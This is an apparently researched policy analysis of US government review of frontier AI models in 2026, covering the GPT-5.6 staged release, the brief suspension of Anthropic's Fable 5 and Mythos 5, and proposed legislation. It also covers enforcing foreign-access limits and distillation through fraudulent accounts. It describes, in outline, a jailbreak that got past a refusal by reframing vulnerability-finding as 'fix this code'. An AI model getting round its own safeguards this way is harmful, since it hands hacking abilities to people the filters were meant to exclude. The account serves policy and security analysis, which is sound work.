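People involved described the 26 June stage differently. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo reported by The Information. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), more mildly referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". After the government cleared the wider launch, a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

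All three statements could be literally true if OpenAI sent officials a list and would not have added anyone the officials objected to. Altman's memo is probably the best guide to how the arrangement worked, because OpenAI had planned an open launch and had no obvious reason to choose to start with 20 customers.

*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from the day of the launch, states that OpenAI had not named any of the approved customers. They could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, and, according to Quartz (2026), through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

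OpenAI presented evidence that the model was safe enough for wider release. It had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many kinds of request. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn how often its filters blocked legitimate security work.

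CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he gave no details, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). Nextgov asked the company whether it had altered the models themselves, but had received no answer by the time it published *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026).

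Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the tests resolved the government's concerns or officials decided that OpenAI had waited long enough. The technical work makes the first explanation plausible. But Altman was also negotiating with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, neither of whom was running the tests.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have gone ahead with a broad release if the reviewers had done nothing. OpenAI said at the launch that the government supported a broad release soon unless further testing raised concerns. On that account, the company could eventually have proceeded without explicit approval. If Lutnick did warn Altman to get approval first, it could not. The question was not tested, because the company waited until it had what it called a green light.

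OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It argued in its announcement that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad. In social media remarks quoted by teiss, Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On the day of the public release, he told CNBC that government testing is good if it is "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next model to go through more smoothly. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) adds that he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

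The praise is weak evidence, because a company in the middle of a negotiation has reason to be polite. The complaint is more informative, because Altman accepted the order's time-limited testing but objected to the selection of customers, for which the order sets no time limit. The government was involved for roughly six weeks, counting about a month of previews and the 13 days between the limited and public launches. A developer that plans only for the 30 days in the order may therefore underestimate the wait.

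### When foreign customers get in

The review of GPT-5.6 had no separate stage for foreign customers. The earliest clear evidence that they had access is from 7 July, when OpenAI announced that it was "expanding preview access globally". Some of the 20 companies in the first group may have been foreign, though OpenAI's complaint about keeping the model from "global partners" suggests few or none were. Foreign customers in the wider preview got the model two days before the American public.

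So a customer in Toronto waited because it was not among the first partners, as a customer in Ohio could have. Under the June order on Anthropic's models, the deciding factor was the Toronto customer's nationality. The two systems also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. The review framework has no known step at which an official must admit foreigners once a model is on general sale, so they get access unless someone intervenes. An export licence requirement keeps them out until BIS acts.

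Allied governments are in a more awkward position than ordinary customers because they want models early enough to test them and protect their own networks. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In mid-October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. That month, the administration decided to stop asking developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, but this did not give Britain or any other ally a right to early access.

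### Later models and the White House Accord

Later models are much harder to follow through the process. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes.

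This division between users is lasting, whereas the partner stage for GPT-5.6 was temporary. A hospital's security team can get Mythos by showing what it needs the model for, but an ordinary customer will not get it by waiting. A developer may find this easier to sustain than a queue, because Anthropic can sell Fable to everyone while it checks applicants for Mythos.

A release date does not show whether officials had a model beforehand, how long they kept it or what changes they requested, and the order does not require anyone to disclose this. The same is true of OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If those models went through review smoothly, the process may have become predictable, as Altman hoped, or officials may have stopped asking for much.

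By then the White House had also turned to how companies run themselves. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits, and presents it as a continuation of self-regulation.

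On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

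These commitments concern a company's safety controls in general, and nothing reported about them changes the 30-day window or the choice of partners for a particular model. Good audits might eventually shorten the reviews, since officials would not have to check a company's safeguards and records from scratch. But the companies will hire their own auditors, which gives an auditor some reason to avoid upsetting its client. The accord is also nonbinding, so a company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly review of its next model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

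### The proposals in Congress

Critics of the voluntary system disagree about what should replace it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic episode showed the voluntary approach failing, and that the United States needs the kind of standing review body the order was written to avoid. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, allow court challenges and possibly let Congress override the restriction.

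Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The decision-maker would therefore be much the same under all three, and clearer than under the August framework, which has several reviewing officials.

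The proposals differ more in what a developer needs before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block a model it judged dangerous.

This difference determines what happens when a regulator does nothing. Suppose four companies submit models in the same fortnight and the regulator has enough staff to test two. If release requires approval, the other two models wait, however safe they are, but if the regulator can only block releases, they go on sale untested. A time limit can soften either result, but Congress would have to choose whether a model passes or fails when the time runs out. If the regulator is understaffed, passing models automatically would expose the public to untested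 models, while failing them automatically would stop developers from releasing models that may be safe.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could shorten the wait for approval, because the evaluators would already be familiar with a model by the time the company was ready to sell it. They might also grow too close to the company's staff, a familiar problem when inspectors spend years at one company. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which would give companies a reason to be careful even after officials had approved a model. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could come out in that time.

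A statute could also give developers a way to appeal. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot use it to force officials to finish a review. When Congress gives an agency the power to approve or block something, companies can usually ask a court to review a refusal or an unreasonable delay, unless the statute rules that out. The Export Control Reform Act largely rules out such court review, which is one reason a developer might prefer a formal licensing law to an informal system backed by export controls.

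A block on release would presumably keep a model from both American and foreign customers. To approve a model only for American customers, officials would probably still have to use export law, which may not cover hosted access. A new release regulator could therefore settle who reviews a model at home, while foreign customers' access could still depend on a second decision by BIS.

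## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the voluntary review began. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its filters redirected requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

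Officials apparently knew about the launch in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the government about it several times and that nobody objected. A source told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. Both accounts come from people close to Anthropic.

Some officials were already unhappy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the problem to Glasswing's growth. The programme began in April with 12 American partners and soon added about 40 more. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, which officials approved. It later told officials it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic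 cut the company off when asked. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. So the jailbreak gave officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

### From a jailbreak to a worldwide shutdown

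*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated Fable's safety controls. But the order seems to have been prompted by a different jailbreak, which researchers at Amazon had found and reported to Anthropic.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House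 to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Lutnick's letter restricting foreign access arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

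### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. By her account, which appears in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers asked Fable to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Through several more manual steps, they turned its answers into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

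Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work that should never have led to an export control. Anthropic made a similar case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. It described the vulnerabilities as minor, already known and simple enough for other public models to find without a jailbreak. It added that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

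*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published after the controls ended, says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the weaknesses described in Amazon's report. It acknowledges, as Anthropic's first statement did not, that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

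Trump adviser David Sacks gave the government's side on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the jailbreak got through the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) adds that officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

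Anthropic's comparison shows that Fable's answers to Amazon were unremarkable, but not how much further the same technique could have gone. To find out, a tester would have to try it on difficult software with undiscovered flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the only evidence it describes is the comparison on Amazon's examples. The government has published no evidence that the technique worked on anything harder. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, though officials were right that a small hole in Fable's safeguards mattered more than the same hole in a weaker model.

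More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories is weaker evidence against the restrictions than it seems, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP quoted a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

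These accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic later fixed the problem by training a new filter, which it could not have done in 90 minutes. Withdrawing the model was therefore the only way to satisfy officials that afternoon. They could fairly call Anthropic's request for more time a refusal to withdraw the model, but Anthropic was not refusing to fix the flaw.

Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter did not explain the concern. The complaint about the letter is fair, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak before officials called. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

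Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, described the decision as more deliberate. S&P Global (2026) reports that at the July hearing he defended the lack of an interagency review by saying that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's job.

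The letter came only about a day after Jassy's call, so any study of this jailbreak must have been quick. Kessler may have meant earlier work on Mythos. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, either CAISI had not finished its tests by 12 June or the order depended on something other than Fable's safeguards, such as the fear that Mythos would leak through a partner. An interagency review might have established which was true before the government cut off a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had.

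### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build these. By 18 June, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would restore access and include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

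Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick during the talks. Amodei kept his distance, which helped reduce friction.

Lutnick wrote to Brown on 26 June that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. The exemption covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the terms quoted by Tech Policy Press. The list included more than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). About 200 firms had used Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, which meant many were still waiting to regain access.

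Access to Mythos now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so a French engineer could use it at a listed American bank but not at a French bank. Anthropic could also check employers much more easily. Lutnick left the restriction on Fable in place. Fable had more safeguards, but anyone could sign up for it, whereas the government knew who would be using Mythos.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

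| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 customers | Mythos 5 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, in the US and abroad | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | None | None |
| 26 June | None | More than 100 listed US organisations cleared |
| 1 July | The public, in the US and abroad | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Foreign partners no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on when to restore their access. So a form of staged approval continued after the legal restriction had ended. Anthropic had good reason to cooperate, because Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the restriction.

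### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives them as detecting and addressing security risks proactively, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane is not a neutral source, because it represented Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, but DW also reports the three commitments and the threat to reimpose the requirement.

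Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter makes the restored Fable slightly less useful than before, because it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which then go to Opus 4.8.

The company published four broader promises:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers.
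- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a common, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic says these combine new proposals with nearly two years of existing cooperation, so it is hard to say how much the government gained by cutting off the models. The executive order of 2 June was already meant to give testers early access. The promise of computing power looks more like a real concession, though Anthropic did not say how much it would provide.

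Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it lets the user do more than existing tools allow, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to turn into a real attack, or is easier to find. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria, but it might score high on ease of discovery because it amounted to asking the model to fix some code. If officials adopted such a scale, a developer could estimate in advance whether a jailbreak would lead to a licence requirement, and officials would find it harder to treat two companies differently for the same flaw.

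### The suspicion of a political motive

Many people suspected that the order was a punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of scaring people about AI to get regulation that favoured the company.

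Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion after the June order. He said that ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic had been "the right move", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). This shows that he was pleased, but not that he had any part in the order. If Kessler is right about the procedure, the order did not need his department's approval. However, the NSA, which reportedly wanted the controls, is part of the Defense Department.

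Officials acted against only one company, although Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about all frontier models. An official told Axios that only Mythos had crossed the threshold at which officials saw a national security threat, and that any later model at that level would also have to go through the administration.

OpenAI's treatment supports that explanation. Two weeks after the order, officials asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit. Chatham House places both cases in a wider turn towards ad hoc government control. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties three days after its own. Officials could say that OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic did not. A sceptic could answer that officials had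 to act on OpenAI to look consistent after restricting Anthropic.

Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes, but his denial is weak evidence because he was one of Anthropic's main critics. There is stronger evidence in the fact that Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm, and that officials had approved the list of 111 Glasswing organisations only weeks before. Anthropic's engineers were also reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. A government trying to ruin the company would probably not have approved the list, accepted this help or lifted the order within three weeks.

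Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security. Accumulated distrust seems a more likely explanation than revenge. Officials had argued with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance and then over the Glasswing list, and when Amodei told them the jailbreak was minor, they were not inclined to believe him. The Pentagon dispute could therefore have made the order more likely even if no one meant it as punishment.

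### Why the controls lasted only 18 days

Anthropic obeyed the order within five hours and did more than it required, so the control held in that narrow sense. It is harder to establish whether the government lifted the order because the control had achieved its purpose.

In a statement quoted in Fox Business, Lutnick said that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The order of events fits this reasonably well, since known organisations got Mythos first and the public got Fable only after Anthropic had built the new filter. However, the filter was for Fable, and Lutnick freed Mythos from all licence requirements on the same day. He had said he restricted both models because they might reach foreign military intelligence, but none of the three commitments requires Anthropic to check who its users are.

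Officials also seem to have settled for much less than they first wanted. If the press accounts are right, they asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass and then accepted a filter that stops one known technique almost every time. CAISI's testers may have persuaded them that the original demand was impossible to meet, or officials may have wanted the dispute to end.

They had reasons to want that. The administration was promoting exports of American AI, and in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball argued that the order had made the strategy behind the administration's export programme irrelevant. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies would conclude they should not build on American AI. The European Union had lost its offer of access to Mythos within days of receiving it.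 Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, was preparing to go public.

The diplomatic part of this explanation doesn't fit the order of events well. If complaints from allies had driven the decision, officials would probably have let some allied organisations back in on 26 June, but they let in none. Pressure from large American companies fits better, because many of them were on the list. Even so, officials can't have been surprised that American customers lost access, since they had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable altogether before they sent the letter.

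The legal explanation is that Commerce gave up an order it might have had to defend in court. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion sued on 23 June and signalled that it would ask for an injunction. Lutnick eased the order three days later and withdrew it a week after the suit. The lawsuit could have sped up the settlement, but it did not start it, since Politico had reported the outline of a deal five days before Legion sued. Kessler still told Congress in July that BIS had the power to restrict models, though an official who privately doubted this would have said the same.

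Most likely, the work on safeguards gave officials a respectable reason to end a restriction that was becoming expensive. The legal weakness probably also made them more eager to settle, but there is less evidence for this.

CAISI's test results, with dates, would be the most useful evidence. If its testers were satisfied only in the last days of June, the safety explanation is much stronger. If they had already judged the original safeguards strong by mid-June, Fable's safeguards can't explain why the public waited until July. Messages between Commerce, the White House and the State Department could show whether anyone argued for lifting the order because of its effect on sales or allies. The Justice Department's advice on the Legion case would show how worried the government was about losing.

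Officials' later conduct could also help distinguish between the explanations. If they imposed a licence requirement again after a similar jailbreak of an equally strong model, that would suggest safety mattered most to them. An informal request would be ambiguous, because it avoids both a lawsuit and a public cutoff of foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act would allow a clearer comparison if it became law, because it would remove much of the legal doubt without changing the commercial and diplomatic drawbacks. If officials then used such orders more often and kept them in place longer, the weakness of the law had probably held them back before.

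## Keeping foreign users out of an online service

Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone in June because it could not tell which users were foreign. Any provider that received a similar order would have the same difficulty, because the order would apply to people and companies and the provider deals with accounts. Depending on how officials write the restriction, the provider may need to know a user's location, nationality and employer, and who owns the employer.

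### What a provider can check

Location is the easiest of these to check. Every request comes from an internet address that usually indicates a country, and software can compare that country with a list with almost no effort. OpenAI publishes the countries where it offers its programming interface and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used anywhere else. The check can miss people who disguise their location, and it may also block honest customers on business trips.

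Nationality is harder to check because sign-up forms don't ask for it, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out. A provider can demand identity documents, and both big American developers do so in some cases. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic has said this takes under five minutes.

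But these checks verify a person's identity, not their citizenship. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept driver's licences, which American states also issue to foreign residents. OpenAI also accepts residence permits. These suggest that the holder is foreign, but the holder may be a permanent resident, whom the deemed-export rule does not count as a foreign person. Even a passport leaves some doubt, because a dual national can choose which passport to show.

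Honest people also fail identity checks, because of a blurry photo or an expired card. If a provider checked 200 million users and wrongly refused one per cent of them, it would shut out two million eligible people.

A provider can check an employer by looking up the company. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* asks for a legal name, an address and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. This shows that the company exists and that the applicant can act for it, but not who works there. An organisation that fails keeps the access it already had, so the check protects only particular models and features.

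Neither developer's instructions include a question about who owns the business. Finding out can mean tracing shares through several holding companies in different countries, some of which don't publish their owners. This costs much more per customer than an ID check, though there are far fewer companies than people. The result also depends on the quality of the records. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a company that resold access to American models and had no obvious link to its parent, the Chinese developer MiniMax.

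### One request through a customer's software

Suppose an insurer in Ohio buys a tool for handling claims from a software firm in Texas. An Indian analyst at the insurer, in the US on a work visa, uses the tool to summarise a claim. The tool sends her request to the software firm's server, which adds instructions and forwards everything to Anthropic under the firm's account. Anthropic sees an American server and an American paying customer, and has no sign that the analyst exists.

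Only the insurer has her nationality on file, because it had to confirm her right to work when it hired her. The software firm has no reason to know it, and the request doesn't include a field for it.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients that a business might have to control every internal tool, automated agent and integration that can reach a restricted model. If a foreign analyst and two American colleagues give an agent a shared job, and it sends requests to the model overnight, it isn't clear whose nationality counts. Some software also switches to a developer's newest model automatically, so a company could start using a restricted model without anyone there deciding to.

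In principle, each firm in the chain could attach a confirmation that the user is eligible, much as banks already pass on information about who is sending a payment. However, R Street notes that the American law requiring banks to check their customers does not apply to AI companies, so a provider would have to write the duty into its contracts and trust its customers to carry it out. That might work for a few hundred large firms with compliance departments, but it would be hard for a four-person start-up.

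Foreign staff at American firms are the hardest case because they pass every check except nationality. A foreign analyst might connect from Ohio and work for an American company with American owners. To exclude her, her employer would have to enforce a nationality rule within a team that shares the same software.

R Street calls compliance with the June order "completely impossible" for this reason. That overstates the difficulty of excluding Anthropic's own foreign employees, since a company can find out its staff's nationalities and bar some of them, though it loses their work. The claim is close to true for customers' employees, at least in the few hours Anthropic had. Lutnick avoided the problem on 26 June by clearing the foreign employees of listed organisations along with their employers.

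### Four rules compared

| Rule | What the provider has to establish | Who gets through wrongly | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of connection | Where the request comes from | Users who hide their location, and foreign subsidiaries in permitted countries | Few |
| Nationality | The citizenship of every end user | Users behind a business customer's account | Many, since every user faces a check |
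| Company ownership | Who controls each business customer | Companies that conceal their owners | Some |
| Approved list | Whether the customer is on the list | Outsiders using a listed organisation's access | Nearly all |

A restriction based on a customer's country is easy to administer but also easy to avoid legally. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that it accuses of working with China's military. The sales were legal because the customers were in Singapore. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had since suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

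Anthropic had closed this gap in its own terms the year before. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled from a jurisdiction where the company doesn't sell, such as China, wherever that organisation operates. This includes companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in those places. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff might prefer. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI firm and reported that it could affect revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars.

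The ownership rule stops sales to companies that buy under their own names, at the cost of legitimate revenue, but it did not keep Alibaba away from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. At least eight months after the rule took effect, people affiliated with Alibaba ran what was, by Anthropic's count, the largest covert operation it has measured.

An approved list is the easiest rule to enforce because the provider refuses everyone by default and only has to recognise a hundred or so organisations that it already has contracts with. Under the other three rules, it has to identify the users it must refuse among millions of strangers. A list also lets the provider study each organisation's usage closely and know whom to call if something looks odd.

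Some evidence suggests that this works. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. All the campaigns it found targeted generally available models. A provider can report only the attempts it notices, but a large attempt should be easier to notice among a few hundred customers than among millions.

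Even with a list of approved customers, people can disagree about who should be on it. The South Korean telecommunications company that worried officials in the spring was in Project Glasswing because Anthropic had selected it. But the list meant that Anthropic knew exactly which customer to cut off once officials objected.

A list limits sales because it excludes almost everyone, including the many customers nobody is worried about. This happened in the last days of June, when listed organisations had regained access to Mythos but nobody had access to Fable. A developer can accept a list for a specialised security model, or for two weeks before a general launch. If it had to sell its main product that way for a year, it would lose most of its market.

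### Resold accounts

People in countries that American developers don't serve can buy access from resellers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a market in China where access sells for as much as 70 to 90 per cent below official prices. The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. The trade is therefore hard to suppress, because it would remain profitable even if every Chinese AI laboratory stopped buying.

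Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic's September report describes a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Verifying the person who opened such an account would not identify the people using it.

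Some of those users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers, secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was an IT operator handling data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, who thought he was using DeepSeek. He was roughly the kind of user that worried Lutnick in June, and DeepSeek was itself barred from using Claude.

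### Distillation and its measured scale

The largest customers for this kind of access want it for distillation. The technique is ordinary. Google sells tools for it, and developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, often through false accounts.

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). That month, Google disclosed that it had disrupted several attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, and TechInformed reports that one cluster involved more than 100,000 prompts.

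Anthropic has published by far the most detailed figures. An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
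| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter to senators that Reuters saw and described in a report carried by Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

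The 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 a day per account, assuming every account was active throughout. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so capping each customer's usage instead of checking nationality only helps if the provider can tell that thousands of accounts belong to the same customer. At the peak of its later campaign, Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 per account, which is much easier to spot.

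The figures are an imperfect measure of what leaked. They include requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded to answer their own customers, and the two companies saved only some of these for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to tidy up material it had already collected. The increase since February also partly reflects better detection. In October, SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours a tougher technology policy towards China, stressed in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such counts are allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified.

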